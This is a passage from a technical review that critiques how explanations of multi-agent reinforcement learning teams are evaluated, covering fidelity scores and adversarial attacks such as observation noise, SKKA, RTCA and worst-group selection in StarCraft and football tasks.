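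$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|},$$

where $R_o$ is the team's original return, $R_e$ is its return when the explanation chooses whom to randomise, and $R_r$ is its return when the choice is random. Dividing by the effect of random choices puts games with very different rewards on the same scale. An RRD of 1 means that the explanation did no better than chance.

| Case | $R_o$ | $R_r$ | $R_e$ | RRD |
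|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked agents help the team | 20 | 17 | 14 | 6/3 = 2 |
| The top-ranked agents harm the team | 20 | 17 | 26 | 6/3 = 2 |
| Random choices hardly matter | 20 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 |

In the first case, replacing the actions of agents selected using the explanation lowers the team's return by 6, while replacing those of randomly selected agents lowers it by 3. In the second, replacing the actions of the agents selected using the explanation raises the return by 6, so those agents were playing worse than random. The RRD is 2 in both cases because it uses absolute values. Yu and colleagues do this on purpose, since a step that incurs a heavy penalty is as critical as one that earns a large reward. This is reasonable for finding which steps most affect the return, but an operator would want to protect the agents in the first case and retrain or replace those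 in the second. Reporting the changes as −6 and +6 would distinguish the two cases with no extra work.

The second case arises more or less often depending on how good the policy is. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues assume that it never arises, meaning that in every state a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. This lets them drop the absolute value from StateMask's objective and maximise the masked agent's return, which cut training time by 16.8% with similar fidelity. The assumption failed for weaker agents in their earlier experiments with StateMask. When they trained a mask net for these agents in the simpler way, the masked agents did better than the originals. In Breakthrough, the gap between the two was 28.57% of the original return, against 12.89% for StateMask. The sign of the change in return therefore matters most for teams that still make mistakes, which are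 the teams people want to repair.

The third row of the table shows the effect of a small denominator. Random choices lower the team's return by only 0.1, so a drop of 0.3 becomes an RRD of 3. Suppose the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3. Over 500 episodes, the difference between two average returns has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the 0.1 in the denominator. The measured 0.1 could easily have been 0.02, which would have made the RRD 15. If randomising one agent has no effect, the three averages differ only by chance. If their errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the RRD exceeds 2 in about 27% of experiments and falls below 1 in half of them. Running more episodes does not help in that case, because the numerator and the denominator shrink together.

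A large denominator causes a different problem. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated attack on a computer network, randomising a step picked by chance changed the reward by 1,444. Randomising the steps AIRS picked changed it by 1,539, giving an RRD of 1.07, and five of the seven other methods scored below 1. Each RRD is the reward difference divided by the same 1,444, so AIRS's lead over the next best method is about 3% on both measures. Yu and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that the lead is much clearer in the reward differences than in the RRD.

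But an RRD of 1.07 doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor. If every step matters about equally, no ranking can do much better than chance. To judge the score, the tester needs to know the highest RRD that any ranking could reach, which means randomising every step in turn. Yu and colleagues calculated that this would take about 512,000 seconds, or nearly six days, for 500 episodes of a driving task, so they rule it out as a way of producing explanations. It is still practical as a check on a small sample, since 20 episodes would take less than six hours. The tester should pick the best step from one set of reruns and measure its effect in another, because otherwise lucky results would inflate the estimate of the highest RRD.

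### EMAI's results

Chen and colleagues compared EMAI with separate StateMasks, value-based scores and gradient scores on three StarCraft maps, two football drills and two particle tasks, with 500 episodes per experiment. EMAI had the highest RRD on all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. All the methods on a task share the same RRD denominator, so the agents EMAI chose had 1.11 to 2.18 times as much effect on the return as those the other methods chose. If the four methods were equally good, the chance of one particular method coming first on all seven tasks would be about 1 in 16,000.

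On 27m_vs_30m, the largest battle, the other methods had RRDs close to 1 or below it. Chen and colleagues call an explanation with an RRD below 1 extremely inaccurate, which seems too harsh for this map. One marine in 27 probably makes little difference to the return, so an RRD slightly below 1 may be noise. Still, these methods gave no useful guidance about which marine to randomise.

The random choices may also switch between agents more often than the explanation's choices do. If an explanation picks the same marine for ten steps in a row, that marine could wander off and die, whereas ten different marines each taking one random step may do no harm. Some of the difference in return would then come from how long the disturbance stays with one agent. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their random choice changes at every step. A stricter control would keep the explanation's sequence of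 choices but shuffle the agents' names, so that each choice lasts just as long but falls on an arbitrary agent.

### Training and testing with the same intervention

EMAI's masking agents learn which team members can act at random without changing the return. The fidelity test also makes team members act at random and measures the return. The value-based and gradient scores come from networks without this training, so EMAI's lead may come partly from the test's similarity to its training.

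Chen and colleagues could reply that training on random actions makes sense because they define importance as the effect of random actions. Training with the same intervention as the test doesn't guarantee success either, since StateMask does this and still did worse than EMAI on every task. Training also mostly masks the least important agents, often several at once, whereas the test masks only the most important one. These are good reasons to believe that EMAI can predict the effect of random actions, but they don't show whether the same agents would matter if something else went wrong, such as a robot stopping dead or a sensor failing.

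Research on teams of language models suggests that the kind of intervention can matter greatly. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly importance is spread across a team, from 0 (one agent has all of it) to 1 (all agents have equal shares). In one experiment, a coordinating agent handed out planning tasks set in the game Minecraft. Removing agents produced a score of 0.58, with importance concentrated on indispensable roles such as the coordinator's. Giving agents a different language model instead produced a score of 0.93. Both interventions are valid, but they measure different things about the team. These agents exchange messages and have assigned roles, so the figures are weak evidence about StarCraft.

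Lu and colleagues also asked a language model to estimate how the team would do without a given agent, which takes much less work than removing the agent. On the Minecraft tasks, GPT-5.4 and three other models served as judges. Their estimates disagreed with the actual results in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success and the team failed. More capable judges were not consistently more accurate.

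For a reinforcement learning team, the obvious check is to repeat the fidelity test with other substitute actions, such as Heuillet and colleagues' alternatives, in which the agent does nothing or copies a teammate, ideally one with the same role. If EMAI's top-ranked agents also have the largest effect when they stand still, its scores reflect more than how much damage an agent can do by acting erratically.

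### Situations the team has never met

Teammates may respond poorly to random actions simply because the situation is new to them, and random actions can be much more extreme than ordinary mistakes. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues draw from the whole permitted range, so a vehicle that normally makes small corrections may swerve hard. Cheng and colleagues exclude the agent's own action from the draw. In CartPole, where the cart can only go left or right, a masked agent always does the opposite of what its policy chose.

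The RRD partly corrects for this, because the random choices in the denominator also put the team in unfamiliar situations, but it corrects only for the average disturbance. If a marine in the middle of the formation obstructs the others when it acts at random, while one at the edge does not, the first will seem more important even if their ordinary actions contribute equally. Someone worried about malfunctioning robots would want to count that disruption, but someone who wants to know what the agent's decisions contribute would want to exclude it.

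Milder interventions keep the team closer to situations it encountered in training. With white-box access, the tester can substitute the policy's second-ranked action instead of a random one. With any kind of access, the tester can intervene for one step instead of the whole episode. The tester can also compare observations after the intervention with those from normal play. If they lie far outside the usual range, part of the measured loss probably comes from the team being in an unfamiliar situation.

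### Agents with a backup

Testing one agent at a time also fails to detect when agents can back each other up, as A and B can in the earlier four-agent team. The fidelity test gives very different results for this team's Shapley ranking and its one-at-a-time ranking. Stopping a randomly chosen agent lowers the team's performance by 0.1 on average, and stopping a random pair lowers it by 0.3.

| Ranking | Loss without its top agent | RRD | Loss without its top two | RRD |
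|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (A and B first) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| One at a time (C and D first) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.33 |

The test gives the Shapley ranking the worst possible score when one agent's actions are replaced, but the Shapley ranking scores best when two agents' actions are replaced. If joint training did lead EMAI to rank A first, Chen and colleagues' test would give it a lower score for doing so.

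Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence for testing one agent at a time. In their teams, this was as good at identifying bottleneck agents as methods that try many combinations, which took 2.2 to 11.9 times as much computation. But a bottleneck is by definition an agent that no other agent can replace, so one would expect the simple test to do well here. Lu and colleagues accept that it is less sensitive to interactions between agents. Their teams also had at most six members, with specialised roles, so there were fewer possible substitutes than in an army of 27 identical marines. Repeating the fidelity test with the top two and top three agents, and comparing each result with random groups of the same size, would take only a few more batches of episodes.

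### Controls and repeats

The RRD tests only the top of the ranking. An explanation that always ranked the most important agent first and the rest at random would get a perfect result. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a complementary test, in which the researcher disturbs the parts that the explanation rates as unimportant and expects little change. For a team, this means randomising the lowest-ranked agent's actions. If the return is normally 20 and falls to 14 with the top-ranked agent randomised, 17 with a random one and 19.5 with the lowest-ranked one, the scores are informative at both ends of the ranking. If randomising the lowest-ranked agent also reduces the return to 14, the RRD is still 2, but the ranking has put last an agent that matters as much as the top-ranked one.

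Reporting these returns with their signs lets people act on them. Lu and colleagues used signed effects to examine a team of language models that makes medical diagnoses. They found that agents that improve the team's accuracy can lower its score for ethical behaviour. By intervening on the counterproductive roles, they raised the ethics score without losing accuracy.

Tests need to repeat the explanation process as well as the game. Averaging over 500 episodes reduces the effect of luck in individual battles, but if all 500 use the same trained masks, they don't show whether training the masks again would produce the same ranking. Yu and colleagues measure this by generating the explanations ten times with different random seeds and calculating the average distance between the resulting scores. If team members are interchangeable, the scores could differ greatly between runs even if each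 run's ranking passes the fidelity test.

### Asking people which explanation they prefer

The StateMask and EMAI papers also report user studies. To evaluate EMAI, Chen and colleagues showed 36 people replays with the critical agents marked by different methods, and asked which explanation fitted their intuition and helped them understand the policy. 75% said that EMAI's explanations were closer to human intuition, and 58% said that EMAI helped to identify flaws in the team's strategy. To evaluate StateMask, Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people, 29% of them experts in explainable reinforcement learning, videos of a robot taking penalty kicks. 71% chose StateMask's explanation over three others as the best match for their intuition when the robot played nearly as well as possible, and 59% did when it played less well.

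These preferences are clear, but they measure agreement with intuition, which can conflict with fidelity. On 27m_vs_30m, EMAI marks as important the marines on the flanks, which spread out to half-surround the enemy. Chen and colleagues consider this manoeuvre essential to winning but hard to spot by watching who hits whom. A viewer who expects the marines that shoot most to matter most could reasonably prefer a worse explanation. Similarly, the 58% figure records whether people thought EMAI helped them find flaws, not whether the flaws were real.

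Boggess and colleagues' studies come closer to measuring understanding because they tested whether people could answer questions about a team and predict its behaviour. The same approach would work for importance scores. Participants could see the marked replay and predict which of two marines would hurt the team more by acting at random, and researchers could check their answers in the simulator.

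## Using the scores to choose whom to attack

EMAI's masking agents learn from random actions, and the fidelity test also uses random actions. An attack can use the explanation to choose a target but disrupt that agent in a different way, such as by adding noise to its observations. If scores learned from random actions also identify the agent whose disruption does the most damage in such an attack, they are informative about more than one kind of failure.

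The drawback is that an attack mixes two things together. When noise hits agent $i$, the team's expected loss is roughly

$$\text{loss}_i \approx p_i \times L_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the noise changes the agent's action and $L_i$ is the average loss when it does. An importance score should track $L_i$. Suppose that changing agent A's action costs the team 0.5, but noise changes it only 10% of the time. Changing agent B's action costs 0.2, and noise changes it 60% of the time. Attacking A then costs the team 0.05 and attacking B costs 0.12. An explanation that correctly ranks A first will guide a weaker attack than one that wrongly ranks B first.

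The strength of the disturbance also matters, whichever agent is the target. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, always attacked the same unit, one of two stalkers in a five-unit StarCraft team, and varied only the attack. The team normally won 99.8% of its games. It won 3.4% when the stalker acted at random, 1.0% when the stalker took the action to which its own network assigned the lowest value, and none when the stalker followed a policy trained to hurt the team. The results varied even more when the attack altered the stalker's observations. The team won 28.7% of games under a simple gradient-based attack and none under a better-designed one. Since the target never changed, a collapse in the win rate is weak evidence that the target was well chosen. To test an explanation, the attacker has to keep the disturbance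 the same and change only the target.

### Random actions at critical steps

Before EMAI, attacks targeted time steps rather than agents. To test EDGE, Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 episodes that a single agent had won and found the 30 time steps that were most often critical. They then ran 500 new games and forced the agent to act at random at those steps. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65.47 percentage points, compared with 19.93 to 30.33 points when the steps were selected using four other explanation methods. The differences were much smaller in two games between simulated robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's attack lowered the win rate by 35.13 points and the next best attack lowered it by 33.93. In the penalty-kick game, the figures were 43.47 and 41.20. The standard deviations were 2 to 6 points over three runs, so neither lead is strong evidence that EDGE's attack is better.

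This test was fairly independent, even though the damage came from random actions. EDGE learns from recordings, so it had never seen what happens when the agent acts at random. The test also used new games, whereas the fidelity test replays the episodes that EDGE has explained. The attack assumes that critical moments come at about the same step in every game. That is reasonable in Pong, where games start alike and the agent keeps the same policy, but the assumption would fail in a game whose timing varies a lot.

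Cheng and colleagues used StateMask to choose 10% of the steps and again forced random actions there, over 500 episodes. The win rate fell by 84.90 points in Pong and 83.00 in StarCraft II, compared with 63.04 and 70.00 when they used EDGE. In StarCraft II, a value-based method lowered it by 77.33 points, and the standard deviations of 5.69 and 7.21 make StateMask's lead over that method unconvincing. StateMask also had an advantage over EDGE because its mask net had trained on random actions.

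Cheng and colleagues also increased the share of attacked steps to 30%. In StarCraft II, all four methods lowered the agent's performance by exactly 97.00 points, presumably because it had no more games to lose. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the drops caused by StateMask and the two value-based methods ranged from 14.80 to 35.93 points when 10% of steps were attacked, but were within 0.06 points of each other at 30%. If the attack is strong enough, the choice of target no longer affects the result. The comparison is therefore useful when attacking a random target does some harm but leaves room for performance to fall much further.

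*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from this kind of work that explanations with higher fidelity guide stronger attacks, and it sensibly warns about the security risks of making explanations public. But for EDGE and StateMask, the conclusion about fidelity is close to true by definition, because the fidelity test and the attack both randomise actions at the top-ranked steps and measure the damage.

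### Noise on the top-ranked agent

For the attack, Chen and colleagues use a different disturbance. At every step, they add noise to the observation of the agent that EMAI ranks highest and leave its teammates' observations unchanged. They ran 500 episodes on each of seven tasks and repeated the attack using three other methods to choose the target. The table gives the change in the team's return, with standard deviations in brackets, for EMAI and for the most and least damaging of the other three methods. The last column divides EMAI's figure by that of the most damaging alternative.

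| Task | EMAI | Most damaging alternative | Least damaging alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | −0.68 (0.22) | StateMask, −0.25 (0.08) | Gradient, −0.19 (0.09) | 2.7 |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | −1.41 (0.18) | StateMask, −0.48 (0.27) | Value-based, −0.35 (0.17) | 2.9 |
| SMAC 8m | −1.43 (0.33) | Value-based, −0.53 (0.25) | Gradient, −0.41 (0.26) | 2.7 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 (0.31) | StateMask, −3.45 (0.61) | Gradient, −3.16 (0.45) | 1.3 |
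| Football, 3 vs 1 | −2.30 (0.28) | StateMask, −1.89 (0.20) | Gradient, −1.34 (0.36) | 1.2 |
| MPE-spread | −23.57 (7.07) | Value-based, −18.14 (7.78) | Gradient, −17.54 (6.60) | 1.3 |
| MPE-reference | −7.18 (0.92) | Value-based, −6.24 (0.88) | Gradient, −5.09 (0.51) | 1.2 |

Attacking the agents EMAI chose did the most damage on every task. The disturbance was the same for all four methods, so the differences come from the choice of target. Unlike the relative reward difference, these figures have signs, so we can see that confusing these agents hurt the team.

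Chen and colleagues put EMAI's advantage at 14% to 289%. Their table gives about 15% to 303%, with the largest value on 27m_vs_30m, where 1.41 divided by 0.35 is 4.03. Rounding doesn't explain the gap between 289% and 303%, since even 1.405 divided by 0.355 gives an advantage of 296%. The discrepancy doesn't change which method came first. More importantly, these large percentages come from small losses. On that map, the team lost about one point more under EMAI's attack than under the value-based attack, and a win is worth about 20.

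On three tasks (the 3 vs 1 drill and both particle tasks), the one-standard-deviation ranges of EMAI and the best alternative overlap. How much this matters depends on what the standard deviations measure. If they measure variation between single episodes, averaging over 500 episodes makes the means very precise, and EMAI's lead of 5.43 on MPE-spread is more than 11 standard errors. If they measure variation between averages from repeated experiments, the same lead is only about half a standard deviation of the difference.

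The second reading fits the StarCraft figures better. A later paper, *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that a QMIX team on 27m_vs_30m wins 94% of its battles, with an average return of 19.24. If a win earns 20, a defeat must earn about 7, and the standard deviation between single battles must be about 3. EMAI's 0.18 is far too small for that, but it is about right for the standard deviation of the difference between two averages of 500 battles. On this reading, EMAI's lead is clear in StarCraft, moderate in football and weak on each particle task alone, but it is unlikely to have finished first on all seven tasks by luck.

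On every StarCraft map, attacking EMAI's targets with noise did about 2.7 times as much damage as attacking those of the best alternative method. When Chen and colleagues masked the top-ranked agents by randomising their actions, EMAI's advantage over any method on any task was at most 2.18 times. The two tests should give similar ratios if noise changed every agent's action equally often and the new actions were about as bad as random ones. EMAI may be picking agents that are both important and easy to confuse. To check, the attacker could give the policy both the clean and the noisy observation at each step and count how often the action differs. Dividing the total loss by the number of changed actions would give a rough estimate of $L_i$.

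The results include no figures for attacks on a randomly chosen agent, so they don't show whether the alternative methods chose better than chance. The masking test gives a partial answer only for 27m_vs_30m, where those methods did about as well as random choice. If the same holds under noise, EMAI's attack was roughly three times as damaging there as an attack on a random marine. The results also include no figures for noise on all the agents at once, so the loss of 1.43 on 8m could be most of the damage that this noise can do to eight marines, or only a small part of it.

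### One victim or the whole team

The later paper includes some of these comparisons for a stronger attack, AdapAM. At each step, a trained network picks one victim and the action that would do the team most harm. Because AdapAM cannot control the victim's actions directly, it uses copies of the agents, trained to imitate them, to find a small change to the victim's observation that should lead the victim to take the chosen action.

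| Task | No attack | AdapAM, one victim per step | Random noise on all agents | Lin and colleagues' attack, fixed victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 8m | 20 | 9.57 | 11.08 | 14.56 |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 | 13.87 | 13.19 | 16.78 |
| Football, counter-attack | 5.21 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.08 |

On 8m, AdapAM's well-planned attack on one marine at a time did more damage than random noise on all eight. On 27m_vs_30m and the other large map, noise on all agents did more damage, but it was also larger than AdapAM's changes. On 27m_vs_30m, the noise changed observed values by up to 0.39, compared with 0.19 for AdapAM, so the comparison doesn't show how the same noise would affect one marine compared with all 27.

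Chen and colleagues take AdapAM's performance as evidence that selecting both the right victim and the right action is important. Both probably matter, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. AdapAM's advantage over the fixed victim could come from choosing better victims, choosing more harmful actions or making more effective changes to the observations. Running AdapAM with a random victim at each step, while letting it choose the action as usual, would isolate the effect of victim choice.

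The unattacked returns also help to interpret EMAI's results in football. If the team in EMAI's counter-attack drill also normally earned about 5.21, noise on EMAI's targets removed around 85% of its return, compared with 61% to 66% for the other methods' targets. Even an attack that removed the entire return would have removed only about 50% more than the best alternative did. EMAI's smaller ratios in football may therefore reflect how little return was left to remove, as with the tied results in StarCraft II.

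### Finding targets without an explanation

An attacker can also search for good targets directly. SKKA, an attack that Yang, Miao and colleagues (2025) present in *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, does this in four stages:

1. Record 10,000 games and train a network to predict the next state from the current state and the agents' actions.
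2. Inside this learned model, attack the whole team for $m$ steps, starting from each possible step in turn. Keep the starting point that changes the predicted outcome most.
3. Within that window, attack one agent at a time and rank the agents by the damage.
4. In the real game, make the highest-ranked agents take their worst actions during the window.

SKKA's third stage uses one-at-a-time intervention in a learned simulator, so it produces a kind of importance score. SKKA assumes white-box access and direct control of the agents' actions, which is much more than EMAI's attack needs.

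Yang and colleagues compared SKKA with random choices, a comparison missing from EMAI's attack table. In a StarCraft battle with five units a side, the team normally won 97.9% of games. It won none when all five units took their worst actions during seven steps chosen by SKKA, and 35% when they did so during seven random steps. This is good evidence that SKKA finds the right moments to attack. The evidence that it finds the right agents is less clear. When SKKA chose three agents and seven steps to attack, the team won 10% of games. When three agents and 30 steps were chosen at random, it won 11%. SKKA needed far fewer steps, but both the agents and the steps differ between these runs. Attacking three random agents during SKKA's seven steps would have tested the choice of agents separately.

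In a 25-step particle task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, Yang and colleagues attacked one agent for ten steps. Attacking in the last ten steps, which requires no search, lowered the average reward slightly more than SKKA did. The reward fell from −1.514 to −1.712 with this rule, to −1.682 with SKKA and to −1.557 with random choices. SKKA did best on the measure it optimises, which is how far the agents end up from the landmarks.

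Tests of an explanation of a team should therefore include simple rules for choosing agents as well as random choice. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its targets with random agents and with the agents that have the most teammates in view. In a StarCraft battle, an obvious rule to try is attacking the marine nearest the enemy. If this did as much damage as attacking the agent EMAI chooses, EMAI's ranking would be of little practical use to an attacker, even if correct.

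### The same noise on different victims

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) provides the cleanest test of target choice. The attack adds a fixed pattern of noise that pushes each agent's observation in a different direction, so that teammates' observations conflict. For example, a different enemy might appear weakest to each of two marines, causing them to split their fire. The attacker doesn't need to see the observations to add this noise. In one version of the attack, the attacker picks victims at random. In the other, a network learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, and the attacker picks the agents whose observations the network predicts best.

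Choosing the victims this way reduced the team's return by an extra 11.5% of its normal value on average in a foraging game, 6.18% in a warehouse task and 6.28% in StarCraft. The effect varied across conditions. With seven of ten marines under attack on the map 10m_vs_11m, choosing the victims added 14.35 percentage points to the loss at the lowest noise level, but at the two higher levels it did slightly less damage than attacking random ones. Each result comes from only 50 episodes, so some of this variation is probably chance.

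These averages are a useful guide to how much target choice can add when the disturbance stays the same. They are small compared with the differences between disturbances in Lin and colleagues' experiment. However, Andam and colleagues attack several agents at once in many of their tests, which leaves less room for choosing targets well. For example, picking seven marines out of ten at random will include most of the good targets.

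The selection rule uses no actions or rewards, so it has no direct information about whose decisions affect the return, yet it still finds better victims than chance. A successful attack, including EMAI's, therefore shows that a method finds good targets for that disturbance, but not that it found them by measuring importance. EMAI's scores have stronger support because two different interventions agree on them. Its top-ranked agents were good targets for the attack and also did the most damage when they acted at random. Neither test shows that EMAI finds the worst possible target, since nobody tried every agent. A score that helps an attacker choose where to add noise also may not help an engineer decide what to change.

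### Running a fair attack test

For a team like the eight marines on 8m, a fair test needs only a few more batches of episodes. The attacker would apply the same noise to the top-ranked agent, a random agent, the lowest-ranked agent, the marine nearest the enemy, and the whole team, each in separate episodes. As in the masking test, a randomly chosen agent should stay under attack for as long at a time as the agents chosen by the explanation.

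Suppose the team loses 8 points when noise is added to every agent, 0.5 when it is added to a random marine and 1.4 when it is added to the top-ranked marine. Using the explanation to choose the target then does nearly three times as much damage as choosing at random, but most of the damage that noise can do still requires adding it to more agents. If the loss for a random marine were 1.3 points instead, the explanation would add almost nothing, even though the loss for the top-ranked marine would still be 1.4.

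Repeating the test at several noise levels would show whether the ranking holds beyond a single level. Andam and colleagues also recommend measuring how long the team takes. In the foraging game, one of their attacks made episodes up to 285% longer. A team of robots under attack may eventually finish its work and lose little reward but use far more energy, which a test based only on return could miss.

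Teammates can also make up for a victim's mistakes, which makes the attack look weak. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by attacking one agent first and then the teammates whose behaviour changes most in response, since they are probably trying to help. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses harmful actions for several agents together, allowing in advance for how far the others could compensate, and then looks for small changes to the observations that produce those actions. EMAI's attack confuses one agent at a time, so it can miss agents that compensate for each other, just as masking one agent at a time can.

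## Finding the group whose failure does most harm

EMAI's attack adds noise to one agent at a time, but in a large team several robots may break down or come under hostile control at once. An operator would want to know which combination's loss would harm the team most. Taking the top few agents from an importance ranking can give the wrong group, even when every score is correct.

### The worst pair in the four-agent team

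The four-agent team from earlier earns 0.6 if A, B or both work, plus 0.2 each from C and D. The table compares the team's loss when two agents stop together with the sum of its losses when each stops alone.

| Agents that stop | Loss together | Sum of losses alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One of A and B, and one of C and D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

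The two agents with the highest one-at-a-time scores, C and D, are therefore not the worst pair to lose.

A greedy search, which builds the group by repeatedly adding the agent that raises the loss most, doesn't find this pair either. It starts with C or D, because removing A or B alone causes no loss. If it starts with C, it adds D next, because that raises the loss by 0.2 and adding A or B doesn't raise it. If the group must have three agents, it then adds A or B and the loss stays at 0.4, whereas removing A, B and C together would cause a loss of 0.8. The error can be much larger. If A and B shared a job worth 0.98, and C and D earned 0.01 each, removing the greedy pair would lose 0.02 and removing the worst pair would lose 0.98.

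*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines the difference in the last column for safety costs and calls it "non-separable safety coupling". If it is zero for every group, adding up the agents' individual scores gives the right answer. It is positive for agents that back each other up. It can also be negative. For example, if a football attack needs both a passer and a shooter, stopping either one ruins the attack, and stopping both does no more harm.

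Some attacks ignore this difference. Andam and colleagues choose a group of victims by adding up individual agents' scores, so they always select the highest-scoring individuals. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to finding the most harmful group, because it attacks one agent first and then the teammates that react most. If it attacked A first, B's action values should change a lot, since the team would then depend on B. If it attacked C first, the teammates' reactions would not identify A or B. Shapley values rank A and B first, but in a team with two such backup pairs, all four agents would tie, and removing one from each pair would do no harm.

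For a small team, the simplest remedy is to test every pair. Eight marines form 28 pairs and 27 marines form 351, so at 500 battles per pair the larger team needs 175,500 battles. A greedy search that starts from the pair whose failure does most harm would find A and B, then add C or D. It could still miss three agents that all back each other up, because removing any two of them would do no harm.

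### Random failure and hostile control

The worst group also depends on what the failed agents do. Suppose one of an agent's 20 possible actions destroys the team's whole return of 1 and the other 19 are harmless. Replacing the agent's action at random for one step reduces the return by 0.05 on average, but a hostile controller would choose the destructive action and reduce it by 1. If any failure by a teammate reduces the return by 0.2, the teammate appears four times as harmful as the agent under random replacement, although a hostile controller could do more damage with the agent.

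Randomising the agent for longer reduces the problem if the ruinous action is always available. Over 20 steps, the chance of taking it at least once is 64%. But if the harm requires five particular actions in a row, a random sequence of five has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching them. Masking will almost never reveal such a weakness, though a trained adversary may well find it.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), which studies teams with secretly compromised members, gives a way to separate the two. For a given policy, the "response gap" is the return under the attack that happened minus the return under the worst possible attack. In the one-step example, the return is 0.95 under random actions and 0 under the worst action, so the gap is 0.95. A masking test measures only the return under random actions, so it can't determine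 the gap.

### Searching for agents and actions together

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the victims and their worst actions at the same time. Their method, RTCA, makes a new choice at every step of the game:

1. Create 400 random candidates. Each one lists the victims and an action for each victim.
2. Make 400 new candidates by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others.
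3. Use a value network to predict the team's return under each candidate, and keep the more damaging ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take the best candidate.
5. Alter the victims' observations slightly so that their own policies choose the listed actions.

This search can find A and B because it scores the pair as a whole. It may still miss them, particularly because step 2 does arithmetic on the agents' identity numbers, which are only labels. The search also depends on the value network accurately predicting what bad actions lead to. The values from the team's training are based on every agent acting well, so Zhou and Liu instead train a new network on games in which the agents sometimes act at random.

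They tested RTCA in StarCraft against attacks that picked their victims at random. On 3s5z, a QMIX team that normally won 90% of its battles won 32% when RTCA attacked one agent per step, and 61% under the next best attack. With two victims per step, the team won none of its battles under RTCA and 10% under the next best attack. On 8m, where all the agents are marines, RTCA did slightly worse than another attack when each had one victim per step, but each figure comes from only 32 battles and the difference is about two battles. As with AdapAM, the results don't separate the effect of choosing victims from the effect of choosing their actions.

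The advantage disappeared with larger groups. With four, six or eight victims on 3s5z, the team won no battles under either RTCA or the strongest competing method. With six or eight, the competing method lowered the return more than RTCA did. With eight, every agent is a victim, so there is no group to choose.

### What one hostile agent can do through its teammates

RTCA plans one step at a time. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one hostile agent to mislead its teammates over a whole episode. A network learns to predict how each teammate will respond to the hostile agent's actions. A second learning agent, used only in training, proposes for each teammate a target action that would hurt the team. The hostile agent earns a reward for damaging the team, plus a bonus for moving teammates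 towards those target actions.

The usual measure of this influence, mutual information, is high when the hostile agent's action helps to predict what a teammate does next. That can happen because the hostile agent changes the teammate's behaviour or because it adapts to what the teammate was going to do anyway. Li and colleagues remove the part of the measure that rewards adapting. In one simulated robot task, leaving that part in made the attack weaker than ordinary adversarial training with no influence bonus.

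The method did the most damage in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, the hostile marine drew some of its teammates off course. The team reached the enemy in two separate groups and then spread its fire over many targets. Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small real robots that had to gather in one place. The hostile robot lured another robot away from the group, which none of the four rival attacks did.

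An agent's capacity for harm therefore includes what it can make its teammates do. Stopping an agent or randomising its actions could easily miss this, since neither is likely to lead the teammates consistently in one wrong direction. But Li and colleagues always took over the first agent on the list, because they assumed that an attacker cannot choose which agent to control. Their results show how much harm that agent could do, but not whether another could do more. Repeating the training for each of ten marines would be practical, but a large team has too many possible groups to repeat it for every one.

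### Choosing a group from a large team

*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes on this larger problem with a method called VAI. The attacker chooses $k$ of the team's $N$ agents at the start of an episode and gives them the most damaging policy it can find:

$$\text{worst-case return} = \min_{S,\,\sigma} J(S, \sigma), \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $S$ is the chosen group, $\sigma$ is its hostile policy, and $J(S, \sigma)$ is the team's expected return when everyone else keeps to the trained policy. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 agents out of 64. Training a hostile policy for one group took about 1.4 hours, so training one for every group in turn would take around 700,000 years.

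Finding the $k$ agents whose failure does most harm is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case without the work growing explosively with the size of the team, so a faster computer wouldn't solve the problem in general. The proof uses another NP-hard problem, maximum coverage, in which one has to pick $k$ sets from an overlapping collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. Any such problem can be turned into a team in which each agent corresponds to a set, each item is worth one point of reward, and compromising an agent destroys all the items in its set. The most damaging $k$ agents then correspond to the $k$ sets with the largest coverage, so a fast method for finding the worst group would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

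In that team, damage overlaps, so two agents failing together never do more harm than the sum of their separate failures. The proof shows that finding the exact worst group is hard even in such a team, without backups, though greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage there. Greedy search has no such guarantee for agents like A and B, whose joint failure does more harm than their separate failures combined.

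### Estimating the worst case from ordinary play

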